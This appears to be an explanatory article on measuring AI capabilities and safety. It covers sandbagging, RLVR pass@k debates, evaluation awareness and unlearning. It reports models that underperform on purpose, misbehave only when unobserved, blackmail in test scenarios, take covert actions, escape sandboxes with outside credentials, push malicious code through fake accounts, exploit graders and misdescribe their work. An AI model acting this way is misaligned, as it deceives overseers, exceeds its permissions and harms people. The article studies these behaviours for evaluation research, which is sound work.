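In a hypothetical example, two models learn to answer 100 yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses has a surprise of 1 bit per question, and one that gives the correct answer a probability of 93% has a surprise of about 0.1 bits. Model A guesses on the first four questions and then reaches 93%, so its total surprise is 4 + 9.6 = 13.6 bits. Subtracting the 10 bits it would have had at 93% from the start leaves 3.6 bits. Model B guesses on the first 60 questions before it reaches 93%, and the same calculation gives 54 bits. Both end up equally accurate, but A needed far less information, as one would expect if it already had the ability.

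A low figure still doesn't prove that the model already had the capability. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about which rule applies, so a model might learn a simple new rule from very few examples.

For a risk assessment, the effort needed to bring out an ability may matter more than whether the ability is new. If fine-tuning on one demonstration makes a model good at breaking into computers, anyone who can fine-tune the model can give it that ability. But to test a developer's claim that this year's model has an ability last year's lacked, evaluators need to know whether the ability is new, so they need to use the same elicitation on both models.

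### Models that hold back for their own reasons

A password lock is artificial and fairly simple, so it may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with tiny models that learned the lock from the start of training rather than later. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but fine-tuning still worked.

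Elicitation can also fail when a model has been trained to hold back. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back in ways that resisted reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the hidden ability. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to hold back when a prompt resembled an evaluation. Their steering method recovered nearly all the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but failed in three of four usable runs in a version where the model wrote freely. It is unknown whether the method would work on sandbagging that nobody deliberately trained.

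A model with its own reasons for holding back might be easier to catch, because it might have to work out in its written reasoning when and how to underperform. But it might also adapt to the evaluator's methods. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it could perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and hold back elsewhere. This depends on whether the model can recognise a test.

Tests on locked models therefore give better evidence that a method is weak than that it is strong. If prompting can't unlock Cedar, an evaluator shouldn't rely on prompting alone to rule out a dangerous ability in a new model. If fine-tuning does unlock Cedar, that shows only that it can undo one kind of lock when the evaluator has a correct demonstration. There may be nobody who can write such a demonstration for open-ended research, or for abilities beyond those of any human expert.

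## Does training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

A model that repairs more faulty programs after further training may have gained an ability, or it may have become reliable at repairs it could already make occasionally. Researchers have debated these two explanations since 2025, mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on an automatic check of the model's answers to mathematics or programming problems. The model before this training is called the base model.

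### Counting attempts

The usual way to compare the two models is to give both many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 4% chance (0.95^64) of failing 64 times in a row, so its pass@64 on that problem is about 96%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

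Since nobody knows p, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Suppose a benchmark has three problems, and the base model solves them 50%, 5% and 0% of the time. The table shows three things that training might do.

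| Hypothetical model | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 65% |
| Trained, more reliable | 90% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Trained, with a new ability | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Trained, but narrower | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 33% |

All three trained models beat the base model on a single attempt. With 64 attempts, the base model almost matches the first trained model, which suggests that training only made that model more reliable. The base model still does much worse than the second, which can solve a problem that the base model can't. It beats the third, which can no longer solve a problem that the base model can.

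### The evidence for reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt per problem, but in almost every test the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could.

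During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The fall may be partly because trained models give less varied answers, so repeated attempts help them less, but the trained model still fell behind when the researchers made its output as random as the base model's. The base model was also quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

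A comparison with a different kind of training makes the result more convincing. A small model trained on solutions written by a much stronger one had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, so pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same on a smaller scale. They took 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This was not a hard test, because a problem counted as wrong before training if the model's single most likely answer was wrong. On average, the base model got these problems right in 23.5% of attempts.

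### What changed inside a small model

Du and colleagues also looked for the change inside a similar model. They tracked one set of features, the kind of interpretable internal patterns that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, across 13 saved versions of the model. Most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. Training strengthened features for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, and weakened some for the objects and units in the problem.

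The automatic check explains much of this, because it rewarded an answer only if it was in the required format. On one problem, the base model worked out the correct answer, 7, but scored nothing because it left off the enclosing tag. The researchers therefore graded every answer twice, and also tried adding the strengthened features to the base model without training it.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the format |
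|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled the model's score in the first column but added 3.3 points in the second, a gain that could be due to chance. Adding the features did at least as well as training in this test, though Du and colleagues report in their summary that it recovers around 80% of the gain from training.

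Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect. Counting correct answers in any format, accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, and better formatting can't explain it. But the gain was measured on single attempts, so the model may just have become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

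They also identified features the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model cut its accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points training had added. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. Perhaps training taught the model to continue a computation it could already start, which is hard to describe as either a new ability or mere formatting.

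### Agents that search

More attempts may not help if each attempt allows too few steps. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director's name and then search for that person. An agent allowed only one search per attempt can't do this however often it tries, unless it already knows or guesses part of the answer.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. When T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that needed two searches, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching where search was allowed.

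| Task (100 questions each) | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last task, the base model was slightly ahead on a single attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model led from about four attempts onwards, and its lead grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the reverse. Fine-tuning on worked examples of the same 200 questions instead reduced the number solved to 73.

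Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but only on linked searches. The limit to linked searches is doubtful, because the agent gained five questions and lost one on both linked and independent searches. With only six questions changing on each task, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Pooling the two tasks gives ten gained and two lost, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence of a real effect. But 64 failures don't prove that a question was beyond the base model. A model that solves a question 1% of the time would still fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

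*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes larger gains in search agents. After three rounds of training, the trained model's best score from two attempts was higher on average than the base model's best from sixteen. The researchers also tested the trained model on questions that the base model had failed in all sixteen attempts. It solved 37.2% of them at least once, although they had been left out of the training. The base model would probably have solved some of them with more attempts, because a model with a 4% chance of solving a question fails sixteen times in a row about half the time. Running the base model for another sixteen attempts would show how many.

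The same report also tested which of an agent's skills the training improved. When an agent's search history gets too long, the agent has to summarise it and continue from the summary. The experiment assigned searching and summarising separately, each to either the base model or the trained model. The base model scored 44% when it did both jobs. The score rose to 54% when the trained model wrote the summaries, but only to 46% when the trained model did the searching instead. The trained model scored 57% when it did both. Most of the gain therefore came from writing better summaries, which a short mathematics problem hardly requires. This may be one reason why training seems to add more to agents than to models that answer in one go.

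### How far to trust the curves

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asked whether the published curves cross only by chance. Estimates for neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so separate error bars at each point can't show whether a crossing is real. Yang instead required the trained model to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. The test covered nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing nine models.

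The comparison depended heavily on the length limit for answers. On the same 1,000 problems, one trained model never fell behind its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens their performance curves crossed, but chance could explain it. At 32,000 they crossed clearly. The base model tends to write longer answers, and answers cut off by the limit count as wrong. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's, which made training look better than it was.

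With the longest limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two small models fell about 2 points behind their base model at 128 attempts, while neither of two larger models clearly fell behind. The crossing therefore occurs in some models, but it is smaller and less general than it first appeared.

Yang also found that an average can hide very different effects on individual problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Training helped with most hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the hard problems the base model could solve, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: training helps when a model's most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is rare.

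Training can make new problems solvable even when the pass@k curve falls, because the curve shows only the balance of problems gained and lost. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a standard training method lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%, which would appear in the total as only a small loss. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed only the problems that the model could not solve at first, and found that some became solvable during training.

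A study's conclusion can also depend on how many attempts per problem it counts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch and found that applying reinforcement learning directly to it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They attribute the drop in pass@32 to the fine-tuning.

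That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study had no such fine-tuning and still fell behind. Yang's own training runs also started from a base model. The model trained with reinforcement learning was ahead until about 200 attempts, then stayed behind up to 4,096. Had the comparison stopped at 32 attempts, those runs would have been counted as gains in ability.

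### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 16 attempts. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses help a base model catch up with a trained one without showing that it can do the mathematics.

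Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Guessing therefore explains little of the result on easy problems, but six AIME problems are too few to say much about hard ones. Yue and colleagues put more trust in the programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, although a workaround might.

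*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the written reasoning is also correct. Using this measure, it argues that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. CoT-Pass@K is designed to exclude lucky guesses, but it depends on a judge that can spot faulty steps. It also assesses only the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

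### One success in a million

Even with perfect grading, someone has to decide how rare a success can be and still count as evidence of ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this threshold matters. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Training that raises each step to 70% raises the probability of solving the whole problem to 0.7^5, or 17%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

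One study trained models only on single operations in made-up algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. Their success rate on these problems depended closely on the product of their success rates on the separate steps.

Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if 128 attempts all fail, which implies a true success rate below about 2.3%, and as within reach if at least one attempt in eight succeeds. By that standard, the model in the five-step example has gained a new ability. But the base model had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a researcher who ran that many would probably say training had made the model more reliable.

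A test of ability has to limit the number of attempts because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random text would eventually contain the right solution given an astronomical number of them. They regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs about 700,000 for an even chance of one success. That success rate is useful only to someone, such as an intruder, who can easily make that many attempts and recognise the one that works.

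Training can't easily use such a rare success either. If a problem comes up a hundred times in training and the model makes eight attempts each time, the chance of even one correct solution to reward is less than one in a thousand. If the model later solves the problem reliably, it has probably improved on easier problems and combined what it learned, as in the five-step example. It seems reasonable to call that a new ability.

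### Four regimes

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* proposes four regimes in place of the two-way choice. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so asking whether the base model could *ever* produce a solution is not very informative. The paper instead uses the model's "accessible support", meaning what the model can practically produce with a limited number of attempts and limited computation.

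| Regime | The base model | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Often succeeds already | Make success steadier, using either examples or rewards |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but within a feasible number of attempts | Make the rare success common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never gets through all the necessary steps | Reinforce solutions that it finds with the help of search, tools or rewards for single steps |
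| Unsupported | Never produces the behaviour | Nothing, without new information or a different model |

Tail reweighting can look like a new ability because it can be so abrupt. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. In the ideal case, it changes the odds between two answers as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

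Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 100 times for every time it gives the right one. If the right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by e^5, or about 148. This makes the right answer about one and a half times as common as the wrong one. The score rises sharply, but the model was already giving the right answer some of the time before training.

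One objection is that reinforcement learning can discover strategies that nobody demonstrated. The paper accepts this but attributes the discoveries to what accompanies the rewards, such as a search procedure that keeps promising partial solutions or a tool that supplies new information. By the same reasoning, new abilities gained through fine-tuning would come from the source of the examples, such as the stronger model in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

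The regimes are useful terms, but they don't settle hard cases. The paper offers no single way to measure accessible support, and the boundary between the second and third regimes depends on the budget. The 29 problems in Du and colleagues' study are clearly cases of tail reweighting. Zhai and colleagues' search agent is harder to classify. They call its gains an expansion of capability, but their own analysis suggests that training mainly shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already used, which seems closer to the second regime than the third.

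### Where the two sides agree

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues argue that training adds new abilities but accept that it may add no new knowledge. Yue and colleagues argue that training adds no new abilities but limit their conclusion to the methods of the time. They left open whether more training would change the result and suggested letting models interact with an environment over many turns, a setting in which Zhai and colleagues and *KARL* later reported gains. Both sides also accept that training can make a model fail at problems it used to solve, and that a higher score on single attempts can't show whether an ability is new.

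Part of the remaining dispute is about words. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 400 attempts to once in six, the two sides can agree on both figures and still disagree about whether to call the change a new ability. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the number of attempts, the length limit, and separate counts of the problems gained and lost.

Settling the rest of the dispute will take more evidence. Apart from *KARL*, these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the training runs were short. Du and colleagues' model improved further with longer training, so results from short runs may understate what reinforcement learning adds to the largest models.

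## Do better safety scores show a changed model?

In a safety test, the developer wants a low score, meaning less blackmail, fewer break-ins, and fewer correct answers about dangerous subjects. A lower score is meant to show that the model has lost a disposition to misbehave or a body of knowledge. A single success can prove that a model has an ability, but this kind of loss is harder to prove because the model could still misbehave after any number of well-behaved runs.

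Suppose a model blackmails someone in 20% of test scenarios before new safety training and in 1% afterwards. The training may have changed the model's behaviour generally, or only taught it the right response to scenarios like those in the test. Or the model may behave well when it recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

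| Explanation | Scenarios like those in training | New scenarios that look like tests | New scenarios that look like real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changed generally | Behaves well | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| It learned the tested cases | Behaves well | Misbehaves as before | Misbehaves as before |
| It behaves well when it recognises a test | Behaves well | Behaves well | Misbehaves as before |

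A real model can be a mixture of all three. The last column matters most to users and is the hardest to fill in, because scenarios built to tempt a model tend to look like tests.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic had to separate the first two explanations when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people. In its test scenarios, a model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model learns from company emails that a man who is about to shut it down is having an affair.

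In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged their misbehaviour over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
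| The same kind of scenarios, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed a model resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests. The researchers produced the better answers in the third row by adding instructions about ethics to the prompt, then deleted those instructions before training. The last row is much less like the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

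The model trained on advice did best overall in a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour on these held-out measures, and Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is the better evidence.

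Including reasons in the training data clearly helps good behaviour carry over to new situations, but the variety of the data, or its distance from the test, seems to matter too. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The large set of test-like scenarios also contained ethical reasoning, yet the model trained on it did worse in the audit than the one trained on advice.

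In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also aimed at harmlessness. In a related project on automated alignment research, Anthropic did not test whether such gains would last through long training on other tasks.

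These experiments are good evidence that the advice-trained model had learned more than the tested cases. They are weaker evidence about evaluation awareness. The models' pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but a model can find a story artificial without having seen it before. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and acted as AIs do in fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on playing a particular character. A model could also recognise the audit as a test.

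### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured "covert actions", such as quietly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave models written principles against covert action and deception, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting.

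The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards, and the smaller o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. A model that had only memorised its training cases would be unlikely to improve this much in environments so different from them.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing their alignment. The researchers intervened on this reasoning and found that covert actions became rarer when a model believed it was in a test and more common when it did not. They concluded that awareness might account for part of the fall. How large that part could be depends on a simple sum:

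overall rate = share of aware runs × rate when aware + share of unaware runs × rate when unaware

A hypothetical model recognises a test in 20% of runs. It acts covertly in 2% of the runs where it recognises the test and 16% of the rest, so its overall rate is 0.4 + 12.8 = 13.2%. If training makes it recognise the test in 90% of runs and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls by about three-quarters, to 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4%. The model still acts covertly in 16% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test.

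Greater awareness alone can't lower this imaginary model's overall rate below 2%, its rate when aware. A fall to 0.4% would mean that the training had also changed its behaviour in at least one of the two situations. Readers can't work out these separate rates from the published totals for o3, so they can't tell from those totals how much of the fall came from awareness and how much from changed behaviour.

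A model is more likely to recognize a crude scenario as a test than a realistic one, and crude scenarios may also differ in how much they tempt it to misbehave. Comparing aware runs with unaware ones is therefore not enough to show whether awareness changed the model's behavior. Changing the model's written reasoning within the same scenario avoids this problem, but it only tests the effect of recognition that the model writes down.

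### Claude Mythos 5.2

The same uncertainty applies to a much larger improvement in a newer model. During a British government evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it reported fewer escapes from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run models they don't fully trust. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the sandbox tests as controlled. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's report on the release.

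The British institute had also tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The two percentages come from different tests, and the second concerns an earlier version of the model, so nobody can combine them into one estimate. But suppose the 96% figure had also applied in Anthropic's sandbox. In 1,000 runs, the model would have considered that it might be in a test in 960, and it would have misused something in 31. If all 31 were among the other 40 runs, the model misbehaves more than three-quarters of the time when it doesn't consider that it might be in a test. If 30 were among the 960 and one was among the 40, considering it makes almost no difference. The total is the same in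 both cases, so an evaluator would need to see the 40 runs separately, and even then 40 is a small sample.

A model can also consider a possibility without believing it. A model that routinely lists "this may be a test" among other possibilities could reach 96% without acting on that possibility.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stricter measure that Anthropic reports in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

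Awareness could explain the most of the fall in misuse if a model never misused anything when it was aware of a test. On that assumption, if awareness in the sandbox had risen from 35% to 43%, the unaware share of runs would have fallen from 65% to 57%, and misuse would have fallen in proportion, from 39% to about 34%, which is still far above 3.1%. For awareness alone to bring misuse down to 3.1%, the model would have to be aware in about 95% of runs, which is close to the British figure. How much awareness explains therefore depends on how often Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 recognised this sandbox as a test, and on whether that recognition affected what they did.

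The Opus 5.5 result is some evidence for a real change. Opus 5.5 misused outside files and credentials about as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although awareness had shaped its choices less often in the audit. So a low misuse rate does not seem to require unusually high awareness, at least if the audit is a fair guide to the sandbox.

Researchers disagreed about this before Mythos 5.2 came out. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the British institute each investigated the July incident and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic rates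 the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That rating may well be right, but the 3.1% is not enough evidence for it on its own.

### Does it matter if the model knows?

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in ordinary use, just as a careful driver may drive as usual with an examiner in the car. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in Claude's constitution. An invariant model's safety scores would be informative no matter how good it became at spotting tests.

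There is some evidence that a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to take a shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards.

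| Share of runs with a shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which kept cheating even when the prompt implied that someone was watching. Fable 5.2 cheated about four-fifths less with the line than without it. An evaluator would therefore measure a 46-point improvement between the two models if the prompt announced the test, and a 23-point improvement if it didn't. On these figures, the newer model behaves better in both conditions, but about half of the larger improvement appears only with the announcement.

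peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the author chose this line because it seemed the most revealing of several from an earlier experiment. It may also have worked partly as an instruction. A model that reads that its behaviour is under measurement could reasonably infer that the user does not want shortcuts, and in the study by Ludwig and colleagues, telling agents to work independently greatly reduced cheating. A useful control would be a line that forbids shortcuts without mentioning a test. If it cut cheating just as much, Fable 5.2 might simply be better at following hints.

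Other results from the same author suggest the improvement is narrower. On a set of environments designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. But in some runs that first looked like grading errors, it had misdescribed its solution, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary benchmark task. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The same doubt may apply to the fall in reward hacking that audits of coding transcripts have found in later models.

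The anti-scheming study is stronger evidence that recognition changes behaviour, because it altered the recognition itself. In 2025, Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal representations associated with recognising a test. According to the model's system card, misbehaviour then rose in some cases, though it generally remained no worse than in earlier models. This suggests that both explanations were partly true of that model. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is also evidence that recognition changes behaviour, since Anthropic's measure counts only transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice. However, cheema complains that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The measure would count both a model that stops to mention that it may be in a test and one that hides a theft because it suspects a test.

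A model that thinks it is being tested may behave worse rather than better, so a safety test can overstate its misbehaviour as well as understate it. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), a model that was supposed to find obscure information on the web recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. This workaround raised its capability score. In the July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated, which may have made the attack seem acceptable.

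Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They advise against dismissing a bad result on the grounds that the model knew nobody was real. In their own case, the maintainer was a real person. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion gives it a reason to behave well that it would not have in real use.

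More realistic tests would help, since inconsistent tool responses or data can reveal that a model is being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. Records of real use avoid most of this problem, but the rate of misconduct in them depends on how often a model has the opportunity. In a report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a kind of misconduct that its monitoring found in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 39% in the sandbox test, which offered a temptation every time. If only one completion in 10,000 offered the opportunity, a model that took every opportunity would also have a rate of 0.01%. The useful figure is misconduct as a share of opportunities, which someone would first have to count in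 the records of real use.

### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Developers sometimes want to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, such as biological weapons, rather than a disposition. Unlearning is training that aims to do this while leaving the model's other abilities intact. It is usually judged by whether the model can no longer answer questions on the subject. But the model could fail because the knowledge is gone or because training has taught it not to use knowledge it still has, much like the password-locked models that researchers build to study sandbagging.

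Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* The test uses facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. The evaluator applies unlearning to all of them, briefly retrains the model on some, and asks about the rest. The model is very unlikely to have learned the remaining facts from the retraining, which never mentioned them.

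Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 30% afterwards. The evaluator retrains it on half the facts, and it then correctly answers 70% of the questions about the other half. It has regained 40 of the 50 lost points without being retrained on those facts, so most of the knowledge was still in the model. If the facts had been related, the model might have inferred some of them. An evaluator can check for that by retraining a model that never knew the facts in the same way, which should improve its score very little.

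With the unlearning methods of the time, this kind of retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later reported that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, where a step is a single update to the model's parameters. The retraining in that paper was not always limited to related facts, so the speed of recovery is the main clue that the models were not learning from scratch.

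*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, explains why a good test score is weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. They trained one model without the unwanted material, so it never learned it, and then trained a knowledgeable model to imitate the first. The imitator gave much the same answers, but a little fine-tuning brought its old abilities back, so it had only been suppressing them.

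The same paper describes a remedy, which is to train a fresh network on the imitator's outputs. The fresh network picked up the behaviour but not the hidden ability. A variant that needs less computation damages the unlearned model's parameters with random noise, then retrains it on its earlier outputs. This could match the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. That saving was measured on small synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, though the method also made unlearning more robust on a more realistic benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

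The more direct approach is never to teach the model the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the existing methods tested could withstand. In 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a way to confine knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses to separate modules of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. A retraining test with the modules off would show how much of that knowledge had spread to the rest of the network.

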